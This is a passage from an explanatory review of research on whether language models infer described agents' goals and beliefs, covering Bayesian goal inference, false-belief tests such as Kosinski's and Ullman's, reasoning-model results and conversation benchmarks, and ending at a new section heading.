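# Do language models infer the goals of described agents and use them to predict actions in new situations?

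## How a text predictor could use a described agent's goal

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting a neural network until it gives high probabilities to the words people actually wrote in a very large body of text. Much of that text describes people pursuing goals, such as a child trying to get the last biscuit. A reader who infers that the child wants the biscuit can guess what the child will do if someone moves it to a higher shelf. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether language models do something similar, and whether it still works in situations that the training text never contained.

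The person in the story is a *described agent*: a person, character or machine that the model has access to only through text about it. A *goal* is an outcome that the agent prefers and will take different routes to reach as circumstances change. Someone who turns left at the corner every morning may just have a habit. But if they are going to the bakery, and turn right when roadworks block the left-hand street, they have a goal. An onlooker who knows only the habit will predict the wrong turn that day.

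The basic training task is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The network processes the opening of a document and gives probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal settings to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text you give it and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an *instruction-tuned model* through post-training, in which they adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant until a helpful reply is the most likely continuation. A *reasoning model* also goes through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward correct answers to problems they can check, and the model comes to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and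 van Duijn, 2026) tests reasoning models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1.

The argument for goal inference is about base models, since it concerns what next-word prediction alone could produce. Many of the published tests use the other two kinds of model. Reasoning models add a complication because they can write out the inference, as in "she walked past the coffee, so she probably wants tea", whether or not the base model had learned to make it internally. De Haan and colleagues also note that the written steps do not always include the reasoning that produced the answer.

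### Andreas's argument

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that we should expect a model trained to predict text to learn more than word statistics. The argument starts with the people who write the text, each of whom has beliefs about the world and some aim in writing. The web as a whole contradicts itself on nearly everything, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person with one set of beliefs wrote it.

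Suppose a text sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Continuing it well depends more on what else someone who believes that would believe than on general knowledge of root vegetables. A predictor that infers from the opening what sort of person is writing will therefore predict the rest better. Because training favors better prediction, it should push networks to represent the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions internally and use them to predict the words that follow.

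Andreas concluded that language models *sometimes* infer *approximate* and *partial* versions of these states, both for the agent who produced a text and for other agents mentioned in it, and that the inferred states causally affect what the model writes.

The steps are not equally well established. People with aims write most of the documents in the training text, though Andreas grants exceptions such as the output of automated processes. It is nearly a theorem that knowing the writer helps prediction. If documents come from a mixture of writers, the ideal next-word probability is an average over the possible writers, each weighted by the probability that this writer produced the text so far. How much this knowledge helps, and on which texts, has to be measured. Whether training produces a model that infers the writer is also an empirical question, because a network of limited size that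 learns by small adjustments may find an easier way to reach nearly the same probabilities.

Andreas tested that step on a toy encyclopedia with three types of contributor. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single contributor. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network to predict them without giving it the contributors' types. A linear classifier could still identify the contributor's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The result is clear, but the setup is very simple. The contributors differ only in their beliefs and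 have no goals.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The networks' activations linearly encoded the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. These probabilities carried information about the whole future of the sequence as well as the next token. A character's goal is a hidden state in the same sense, though a much messier one.

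Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3-7B, a language model with public checkpoints from many points in its training. They gave the base model a third-person description of a character ("Alex", who means to cause harm) and a situation (Alex finds a neighbour's wallet), and let it continue the text. They averaged its activations over the text it produced, then subtracted the average for the opposite sort of character. The result is a direction in the network's activation space. Such directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, though the timing varied a lot by trait, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Adding such a direction to the activations of the finished instruction-tuned model still pushed its answers towards the trait. This is evidence about described agents, since the prompt describes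 somebody, but the directions correspond to traits rather than goals. Malice affects the tone of every sentence, and a network could pick up that tone without working out what Alex is trying to get.

Researchers who build on this idea still treat it as unsettled. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain AI assistants as characters that an underlying text predictor has learned to simulate, and say they are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents as a hypothesis the claim that pre-training teaches models to simulate the people in the corpus.

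### Good prediction from surface associations

The main objection is that a predictor can succeed using surface associations alone. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits simulated with Newton's laws until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training set. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. This task would be easy for a physicist who predicts orbits from gravity, but the transformer produced poor force vectors, and its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaved as if it had learned a bundle of task-specific rules of thumb. Similarly, a language model might predict what characters do in familiar kinds of stories without internally representing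 what they want.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with street maps. Transformers learned to continue routes through Manhattan with near-perfect accuracy, but the maps that researchers reconstructed from them had streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other roads. In a repeat of the experiment, every network chose a legal next turn 100% of the time, including those whose reconstructed maps were poor.

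Training a network to predict sequences sometimes leads it to learn the rules that produce them. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained networks on sequences of actions from five planning puzzles, where it is possible to check exactly whether a network has learned the rules. A standard transformer generalised strongly with one variant of the attention mechanism but broke down on long sequences without it. The outcome therefore depends on details of the architecture that are not part of the general argument.

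All of these networks learned one narrow kind of sequence. A language model trains on far more varied text, which ought to favour a general account of what people want over a separate trick for each kind of story. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that next-token prediction on sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach a network about actions and their effects, but warns that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate knowledge of what an action will bring about. It seems reasonable to hope that varied text has this effect, but only tests on stories can show whether it does.

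### The writer and the character

The evidence Andreas reviewed is mostly about writers. For example, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017 and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Whether a review is favourable reflects the reviewer's opinion, which affects almost everything the reviewer writes.

A character in a story is one step further removed from the text than its author, because the character didn't write it. Andreas's evidence about characters is a few sample continuations from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022. In the story, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall together. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted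 the ball would land first. The model seems to represent what Pat believes, but it may only be relying on the word "physicist" tending to appear near correct physics.

Marks and colleagues give a richer example, from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been after the same post for months. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. They say that writing this requires modelling the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the story's implicit author. The author matters because a novelist who needs a twist may have a character act against every sign the reader has had, and in a satire everyone may behave like a fool. So predicting what a character does next means predicting what the author will report, which in fiction may differ from what the character's goals suggest.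 In the plain vignettes that psychologists write, the two are nearly the same.

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict behaviour from them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over language models to two meanings of "having" theory of mind, which are giving the same answers as people about other minds and reaching those answers by the same computation. A lookup table, for example, can match people's answers to multiplication problems without multiplying. Predicting actions in new situations falls somewhere between the two meanings. It is still a test of answers, but a lookup table would fail it because it has no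 entries for new questions.

### Mara and the tea stand

Reasoning about an agent runs in two directions. *Forward prediction* goes from an agent's goal, beliefs and situation to its next action. *Inverse inference* goes from an agent's actions back to the goals or beliefs that would explain them. In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, wrote down how the two combine, for an observer who has watched a mouse run to some cheese and must say which way it will run from a new starting point. Adapted to text, their formula is:

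P(next action | text) = sum over goals g of P(next action | g, new situation) × P(g | text)

The upright bar means "given". *Text* is everything in the story so far, and g is a goal the agent might have. P(g | text) is the probability of that goal given the story, which is the inverse inference. P(next action | g, new situation) is the probability that someone with goal g would take the action in the new situation, which is the forward prediction. Multiplying the two for each goal and adding the results gives the overall probability of the action.

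In a story, Mara walks past a nearby café that sells only coffee to a farther one that sells coffee and tea. We might assume that, before the walk, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.7 and tea 0.3. Someone who wants coffee would rarely walk on, so we might set the probability of the walk at 0.1 if she wants coffee and 0.9 if she wants tea. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the walk given that goal: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for coffee and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for tea. Dividing 0.27 by the total, 0.34, gives a new probability of about 0.79 that she wants tea.

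Mara is now in an airport, with a coffee stand beside her and a tea stand at the far end of the hall. She goes to the tea stand with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.05 if she wants coffee. The formula gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.794 + 0.05 × 0.206 = 0.725 that she goes to the tea stand. Without the scene at the cafés, it would have given 0.305.

A predictor that has learned only "people use the nearest stand" predicts that Mara will stop for coffee. One that has learned "Mara goes to the far one" predicts her choice at the airport correctly, but only by luck. If the stands are swapped so that the tea is beside her, it predicts that she will walk the length of the hall for coffee, whereas the formula, with the same figures for effort, gives that trip a probability of 0.225. Baker and colleagues made this criticism in 2005 of earlier methods that recorded which action an agent takes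 in each state, because such records do not carry over when the environment changes. They also describe experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues in which infants too young to talk watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. Once the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, if the circle still jumped than if it went straight.

The 0.9 and the 0.05 could come from assuming a roughly rational agent, as Baker and colleagues do. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for the agent's goal, minus the effort it takes, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. With two options, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 mean that β times the difference in Q is ln 9, about 2.2. A language model would have to learn the equivalent from text, such as that people dislike walking but will do it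 to get something they want. It would also need to keep track of the situation, and older models could already do some of this. Andreas reports that Li and colleagues (2021) recovered facts about described objects from the activations of two models, BART and T5, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the activations for a full beaker to make it empty, the models stopped generating instructions to pour it out.

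The formula makes two assumptions that often fail in stories. The first is that Mara's goal stays the same from the cafés to the airport, but many people drink tea at lunch and coffee before a flight. The second is that she knows what each stand sells. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) states that this simple version is a special case, in which the agent sees everything and so has true beliefs. If the tea stand closed an hour ago and Mara doesn't know, she will still head for it. To predict that, the sum must run over her possible beliefs as well as her possible goals. The standard test of this kind of prediction is the false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change and acts on out-of-date information.

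### Three other ways to be right

If a model reads the story and answers that Mara will go to the tea stand, it may have inferred her goal. Or it may have followed a familiar script, relied on its own knowledge of the facts, or recalled the text.

A *familiar script* is a stock sequence of events that the continuation follows. David's lukewarm reference could come from one, since office rivals in fiction often do that sort of thing. In a plainer case from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

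Predictions based on the *reader's own knowledge of the facts* are correct whenever the character knows what the reader knows, which is most of the time in ordinary stories. They go wrong when the character's knowledge differs from the reader's. De Haan and colleagues found a related error in Grok-3-mini, a 2025 model, which answered incorrectly about one of their stories because it merged what two characters knew.

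*Recall of the text* is possible when the story or a close copy was in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Hu and colleagues add that developers of commercial models can train them on published failures, which raises the score by adding answers without changing the model's method.

Psychologists already had two criteria for a valid theory-of-mind task, which De Haan and colleagues restate. *Non-merging* requires the mental state in question to differ from the test-taker's own, so that test-takers can't answer from their own knowledge. *Mentalizing* requires that no simpler process, such as following a script or recalling an answer, is enough to succeed. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, a review of the classic tests for people, found that the majority do not require anyone to represent another's mental state. A high score on a classic test is therefore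 weak evidence about a language model, even if the test was not in its training data.

### New situations and altered prompts

The explanations differ in how the model's answers should change when the story changes. A *novel situation* is one that the model cannot answer from memory, and there are three levels of difficulty. The easiest is a reworded story, with the same plot but new names and phrasing. The next is the same decision in another setting, as when Mara's choice between nearby coffee and more distant tea moves from the street to the airport. The hardest is a new decision by a known character. For example, after several chapters about Mara, the model might have to predict whether she packs tea bags for a walking holiday.

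A *perturbation* is a deliberate edit to the prompt. One kind should leave the right answer unchanged. Even if she is renamed Nadia, the cafés become kiosks, and the prompt mentions rain, she should still cross the hall. The other kind should reverse the right answer. If the prompt adds that the near café was closed, everybody would walk past it whatever they wanted to drink, so her walk is no evidence that she wants tea. The probability that she wants tea stays at 0.3, the probability that she goes to the far airport stand is about 0.31 instead of 0.73, and the best guess becomes the coffee stand beside her.

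| If the correct answer came from | Reworded story | Same decision, another setting | New decision, known character | Edit that should change nothing | Edit that should reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | still right | still right | still right | answer stays | answer reverses |
| Familiar script | right while the cues survive | right if the new setting has a script with the same ending | right when the character does the usual thing | answer stays unless a cue goes | old answer stays if the cues do |
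| Reader's knowledge of the facts | still right | right if the character is well informed | right if the character is well informed | answer changes if the edit adds a fact hidden from the character | old answer stays if only the character's knowledge changes |
| Recall of the text | weaker as the wording drifts | mostly wrong | right only if the decision is in a remembered text | weaker | old answer stays |

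Rewording alone is the easiest check, but it detects little besides recall. To expose a model that relies on its own knowledge of the facts, the edit must separate those facts from what the character knows. For example, if the tea stand closes without Mara finding out, the right answer stays the same, but that model's answer changes.

Each kind of edit is weak evidence without the other. A model that always answers "the far stand" passes every test in which the edit should not change the answer. For the same reason, Vafa and colleagues use two separate measures in their work on orbits and board games. They measure whether a network makes similar predictions for inputs that share an underlying state, and whether it makes different predictions for inputs that do not. A network that gives one answer to everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

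Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues point out that more sophisticated edits add other demands, such as longer stories, more characters or some physics, and that people also do worse on some of the altered stories. A model that still predicts Mara will go for the tea after the near café has closed may be able to predict what thirsty people do, but have failed to keep track of the closure. Hu and colleagues recommend control conditions for such demands, and scores from human readers on the same items. For Mara, the control could simply be to ask whether the near café was open.

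## False-belief stories and what happens when they are reworded

A reader who knows that a tea stand closed an hour ago has to set that knowledge aside to predict that Mara, who doesn't know, will still go there. Psychologists have tested children on stories like this since the 1980s, and researchers have given the two standard types to language models.

In an *unexpected transfer* story, a character moves something while its owner is away. John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is out, Mark takes the cat from the basket, shuts it in a box and goes to work. John comes home wanting to play with the cat. He will look in the basket, because that is where he left it. A reader who considers only where the cat actually is will wrongly answer that John will look in the box.

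"Where will he look?" is a question about an action, so the answer depends on what John wants as well as what he believes. If he wanted a sandwich, he would open neither container, whatever he believed about the cat. If he wanted the cat and had watched Mark move it, he would look in the box. The story states John's goal, so a model doesn't have to infer it, and the sum over goals in the formula for Mara shrinks to one term. The model only has to work out John's belief from what he saw and predict the action that fits. It can get the belief right and still get the action wrong, so a later benchmark, SimpleToM, tests the two separately.

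In an *unexpected contents* story, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't open the bag, so if she phones a friend about it, she will say she has a bag of chocolate. An early prompt for this story had the model fill in what Sam loves eating, in a sentence that also said she was delighted with the bag. This takes a small inverse inference, from her delight and her belief about the bag to what she likes, and it is the closest these stories come to testing goal inference.

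### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, built 40 tasks from stories like these, including those about John's cat and Sam's popcorn, and gave them to 11 language models. The test became much stricter over several versions of the paper between February 2023 and its publication in the journal PNAS in 2024.

A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021. The models' training data ended the following month, so they are unlikely to have seen these stories, though they had surely seen similar ones. Kosinski later added three *true-belief controls* to each story, which are near-copies in which the character has the right information and the correct prediction matches the facts. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label; in another, the label is accurate; and in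 the third, a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. All four stories are then repeated with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight versions comes with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solves the task only if it gets all 16 answers right. Guessing at random between two answers to each question would solve about one task in 65,000.

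The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compares GPT-4's overall score with the performance of six-year-olds, using a meta-analysis of 178 studies, and notes that studies of people usually score answers less strictly.

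GPT-3-davinci-003 scored 90% on the original stories, 60% after Kosinski revised the wording, and 20% once the controls were added. Much of its early success therefore had little to do with what the character knew. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over the same changes, which is a much better sign that its answers depended on what the character knew.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and checked the prediction after each. After the opening sentence, GPT-4 gave a probability of nearly 100% that Sam believed there was popcorn inside. The probability of chocolate rose once the story mentioned the false label, and chocolate completely replaced popcorn when the story said that Sam does not look inside. The prediction changed at the sentences where it should have, which is hard to explain by recall of a stock ending. However, this is only one story, with a similar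 check on the cat story.

One of Kosinski's supporting arguments looks weak. Scores on the two types of story correlate at 0.98 across the 11 models, which Kosinski takes as a sign that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. But the models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the later ones are better at nearly everything, so almost any two language tasks would correlate strongly across them.

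### Ullman's eight edits

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper in the month it came out. Ullman edited the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each, keeping most of the wording but removing the reason for the false belief. He tested GPT-3-davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5. The model had answered both original stories correctly, giving "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "basket" 98%.

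| Edit | Why the answer should change | GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of clear plastic | Sam can see the popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes her | She has better information than the label | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in it | chocolate, 87% |
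| The cat goes from a glass chest to a clear plastic box | John can see the cat when he comes in | chest, 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | John can see the cat | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | John knows about the move | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | basket, 99% |

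Each time, GPT-3.5 kept the answer that had been correct before the edit. This would be expected if it were following a familiar script, in which the label fools somebody and the person who comes back looks in the old place.

GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent about the same character. In the story with the clear bag, it completed "she believes that the bag is full of" with chocolate. When the prompt said that Sam was delighted and loved eating something, it chose popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. A reader with one coherent picture of Sam would not say both that she believes the bag is full of chocolate and that she is delighted because she loves popcorn. Ullman first reported chocolate for the second prompt too, but traced that result to a stray double space, which raised chocolate to 53%.

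GPT-3.5 did slightly better on questions about action than on questions about belief. It gave the box a 43% probability when asked where Mark would *look* for the cat he had moved there himself, but only 1% when asked where he *thinks* the cat is. The other three cat stories show a smaller gap in the same direction. The word "thinks" may itself be a cue for a false belief.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues took this approach further in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioners. Hu and colleagues report that the team tested models on a wide set of theory-of-mind tasks and that the models failed on adversarial examples, which suggests that shallow heuristics could account for their successes. In one altered story, an engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files but is labeled as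 video. Her boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it.

Hu and colleagues' criticism of such items also applies to Ullman's. A child watching puppets act out the scene can ignore the label, but readers of a written story generally assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason. Ending the story with Sam reading the label therefore suggests that the label matters to what she believes. Ullman found that GPT-3.5 was especially prone to error when the reading came last, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a script.

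People make some of these mistakes too. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the standard false-belief stories to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, and all three performed at ceiling, even on newly written items. They then tested edits like Ullman's in a control study. The GPT models did badly on these, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the edits. Hu and colleagues add that the models still did significantly worse than the people. The human failures weaken Ullman's assumption that anyone with a theory of mind will find these edits trivial.

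In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the clear-bag story in small steps, each designed to test one hypothesis about why models fail it. Their results suggest that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. If so, the models went wrong in working out what Sam could see, before they got to her beliefs.

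### New stories for reasoning models

Ullman's 2023 stories may since have become training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude) and ran Claude a second time with its reasoning switched off. Each story has two questions. An answer earns two points if the result and the reasoning are both correct, and one if the reasoning comes close or the model changes its answer when questioned. The table gives the two scores for each story, halved so that 1 is full marks.

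| Story | GPT-5 | Claude | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: see-through shoe box with a wrong label | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1B: a road sign that the driver cannot read | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1C: a friend says to ignore the label | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1D: he wrote the wrong label himself | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
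| 2A: a flower moves between see-through containers | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2B: a flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2C: a phone call tells him about the move | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

With 2A and 2B excluded, the reasoning models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10. On the four questions in 2A and 2B, only GPT-5 earned any marks, for two half-right answers.

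In 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In 2B, Adu leaves the flower *on* a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. In both stories, Adu should be able to see the flower when he returns, but the models nearly always predicted that he would look where he had left it. Claude's summary of its reasoning on 2B gives the flower's locations correctly and includes Adu's absence during the move, but it labels the story "a classic false belief task" and omits that the flower is in plain view.

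The first of De Haan and colleagues' two conclusions is that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new ability. They rely on a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding answers its base model could already find, but doesn't help it find answers the base model couldn't. In their own comparison, Claude scored 10 on the ten easier questions with reasoning and 7 without. That gap fits their conclusion, but it is based on only five stories. Claude without reasoning is also not a base model, as they acknowledge, so the comparison can't show what training on next-word prediction alone had produced.

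They also conclude that 2A and 2B are hard because the reader has to picture the room. They argue that people do this without noticing, while a language model has to derive the scene from the words in several steps. They point to another of their tests, where Claude and Grok-3-mini read a sarcastic father's "everything is so clean now" as sincere, assuming that he had not yet seen the flour all over the kitchen. Anyone picturing the kitchen would think that nearly impossible.

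The shoe-box story is evidence against this, at least in its simple form. The models handled a see-through box when the text added that you can see what is inside, so they can use transparency once the text states its consequence. In 2A, they failed to infer "Adu sees the flower" from "Adu enters the room". Pi and colleagues found that earlier models missed the same kind of common-sense step, which a sentence can express as well as a picture can.

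A learned script would explain 2A and 2B just as well. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a PNAS letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted something like this. They suspected that developers had explicitly trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, and said that such a model would attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with the familiar structure, even if the container was transparent. De Haan and colleagues reject this explanation because recognising the classic test would not account for the models' improvement on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. But a model can improve at many tasks and still use the script for a story that looks exactly like the classic one.

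Some of the figures they reproduce from Kim and colleagues (2025) support the script explanation more strongly than their own stories do. ParaphrasedToMi is a set of reworded stories similar to the Sally-Anne test, some with false beliefs and some with true ones. As OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to medium to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 90.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on the true-belief questions fell from 65.5% to 38.5% to 28.5%. Its overall score stayed at about 64%. With more reasoning, the model predicted more often that the character was mistaken, but it didn't get better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. OpenAI's o1 did improve on the true-belief questions with more effort, but only from 37% to 49%.

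The script can't be very rigid, though, because all four reasoning models got story 2C right. It has the same plot as 2B, except that the flower is inside the containers and Lin phones Adu about the move. The models seem to abandon the usual ending when the character's knowledge is stated in the text, but not when they have to infer it from what he can see.

The two stories also have problems. Ullman's version of 2B says that John looks around the room. The new version drops that sentence and keeps the one saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Someone who has just come through the door might well glance at the chest first, so a careful human reader could give the "wrong" answer. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on the new stories. With one story per principle and grading by hand, one ambiguous sentence can produce a row of zeros.

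They wrote a story that could have distinguished between the explanations. Like the last of Ullman's edits, it asks where the person who moved the flower will look for it. Answering doesn't require picturing the room, so a model that fails is probably following the script. They include the story in an appendix but report no scores for it.

### Conversations and searched-for stories

FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk instead of narrated stories. Several people chat, one leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person who left returns. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers questions about who knows what, such as what the returning person believes about the topic they missed or which people could answer a question about it.

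All the questions about one conversation depend on who was present at each point. A reader who has worked that out should answer all of them correctly, and people do about equally well on every type. The benchmark's "All" score therefore gives credit for a conversation only if every answer is correct. Inconsistency lowers this score sharply. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five questions correctly would pass only 59% of the conversations.

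In 2023, the best model was GPT-4, with an "All" score of 12.3, while graduate students scored 87.5. In the 2025 figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.4 and R1 scored 37.9. Models without reasoning training still scored low, with GPT-4o at 11.1 and Llama 3.3 at 0. The smaller reasoning models did no better, and o3-mini scored 1.9 even at high effort. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

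The rise is too big to be an artefact, but the exact distance to the human score is uncertain. The rerun used 174 of the 870 sets of questions, which alone leaves a margin of about seven points either way. It also used a language model as grader instead of the original automatic scoring, while the human score still comes from 2023. Some of the items are doubtful too. In one conversation, Elena hears about Collin's family tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and that reading is at least as good.

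Other errors in the rerun are harder to excuse. Claude Opus 4.8 said a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left someone off a list of people who knew a fact because he had never said he knew it, although his presence in the conversation made that clear. The models did better when choosing between two options than when producing the full list. FANToM provides little evidence about goal inference, since nobody in its conversations has to act on what they know. It does show that the leading models of 2026 can usually keep track of who heard what in a fairly long conversation, which their predecessors could not.

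*ExploreToM* (Sclar and colleagues, 2024) automated what Ullman had done by hand. A program assembles stories from a small set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. It tracks what each character knows after every step so that it can mark the answers, and it searches for combinations of actions that a model gets wrong. On some of the resulting sets, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored in single figures. Because these stories were selected for being hard, the scores don't show how often a model would fail on an ordinary one. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on these stories or on those of de Haan and colleagues.

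### What a failed variant shows

Ullman argues that a few failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but completely fails at 213 × 261, its 99% average overstates its ability to multiply. The failure suggests that it memorised the small products, because a general method would also work on larger numbers. Ullman adds that people readily attribute minds to things that don't have them, so we should presume that a model lacks theory of mind until there is strong evidence otherwise.

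Kosinski replied in later versions of the paper that Ullman had edited two of the 40 tasks, and that eight hand-picked failures don't show how often the model fails. He added that failures can't prove an ability is absent, and that they may have other causes. Poor children once failed an intelligence test question because they had never come across the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 may have failed with the clear bag because it didn't understand transparency.

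Which of them is right depends on what ability the model is claimed to have. If the claim is that it has a general method that works whenever the story supplies the necessary facts, then Ullman's weighting is fair and a single clean failure is strong evidence against the claim. Andreas claimed only that models sometimes infer partial versions of what an agent believes and wants. No number of failures can refute that weaker claim, but supporting it requires successes that the shortcuts can't explain. GPT-4's sentence-by-sentence answers and the phone call in 2C are reasonable candidates.

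The multiplication example is also less clear-cut, because many people who know how to multiply get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Someone who carries out the method badly makes scattered errors and often corrects them on a second attempt, while someone using a shortcut confidently repeats the shortcut's answer. By that standard, GPT-3.5's replies to Ullman look mostly like a shortcut. Asked directly what the character believed, it gave the old answer after every edit, with a probability of 87% or more. Its other answers were less uniform. It gave the basket only 54% when asked where Mark would look for the cat, and it said Sam loved popcorn when the bag was transparent. The transparency explanation applies to only two of the eight edits, and not to the friend's advice, the label Sam wrote herself or the question about Mark.

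The results for the 2025 models are mixed. Claude without reasoning said that Jake would expect shoes in a box he had filled with toys. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it switched to the right answer. They take this as a sign that Claude had the ability but didn't draw on it reliably. That may be so, but Claude began its second reply by agreeing that they were right to question it, so it might have abandoned a correct answer just as quickly. On 2A and 2B, almost all the errors went in the same direction, as they would if the models were using a shortcut, but it's hard to be confident with two imperfect stories and no human scores.

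Ullman expected later models to pass his edited stories, but argued that one could still reasonably deny that they had a theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour. Hu and colleagues take a similar view. The process matters less directly for predicting what a described agent will do. A method that correctly predicts what John, Sam and Adu will do in enough new stories is useful however it works. But the stories must be new. Ullman declined to publish a generator for his edits because he thought developers could train a model on its output until it passed, without anyone finding out what the model had learned.

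## Open models tested on matched true-belief and false-belief stories

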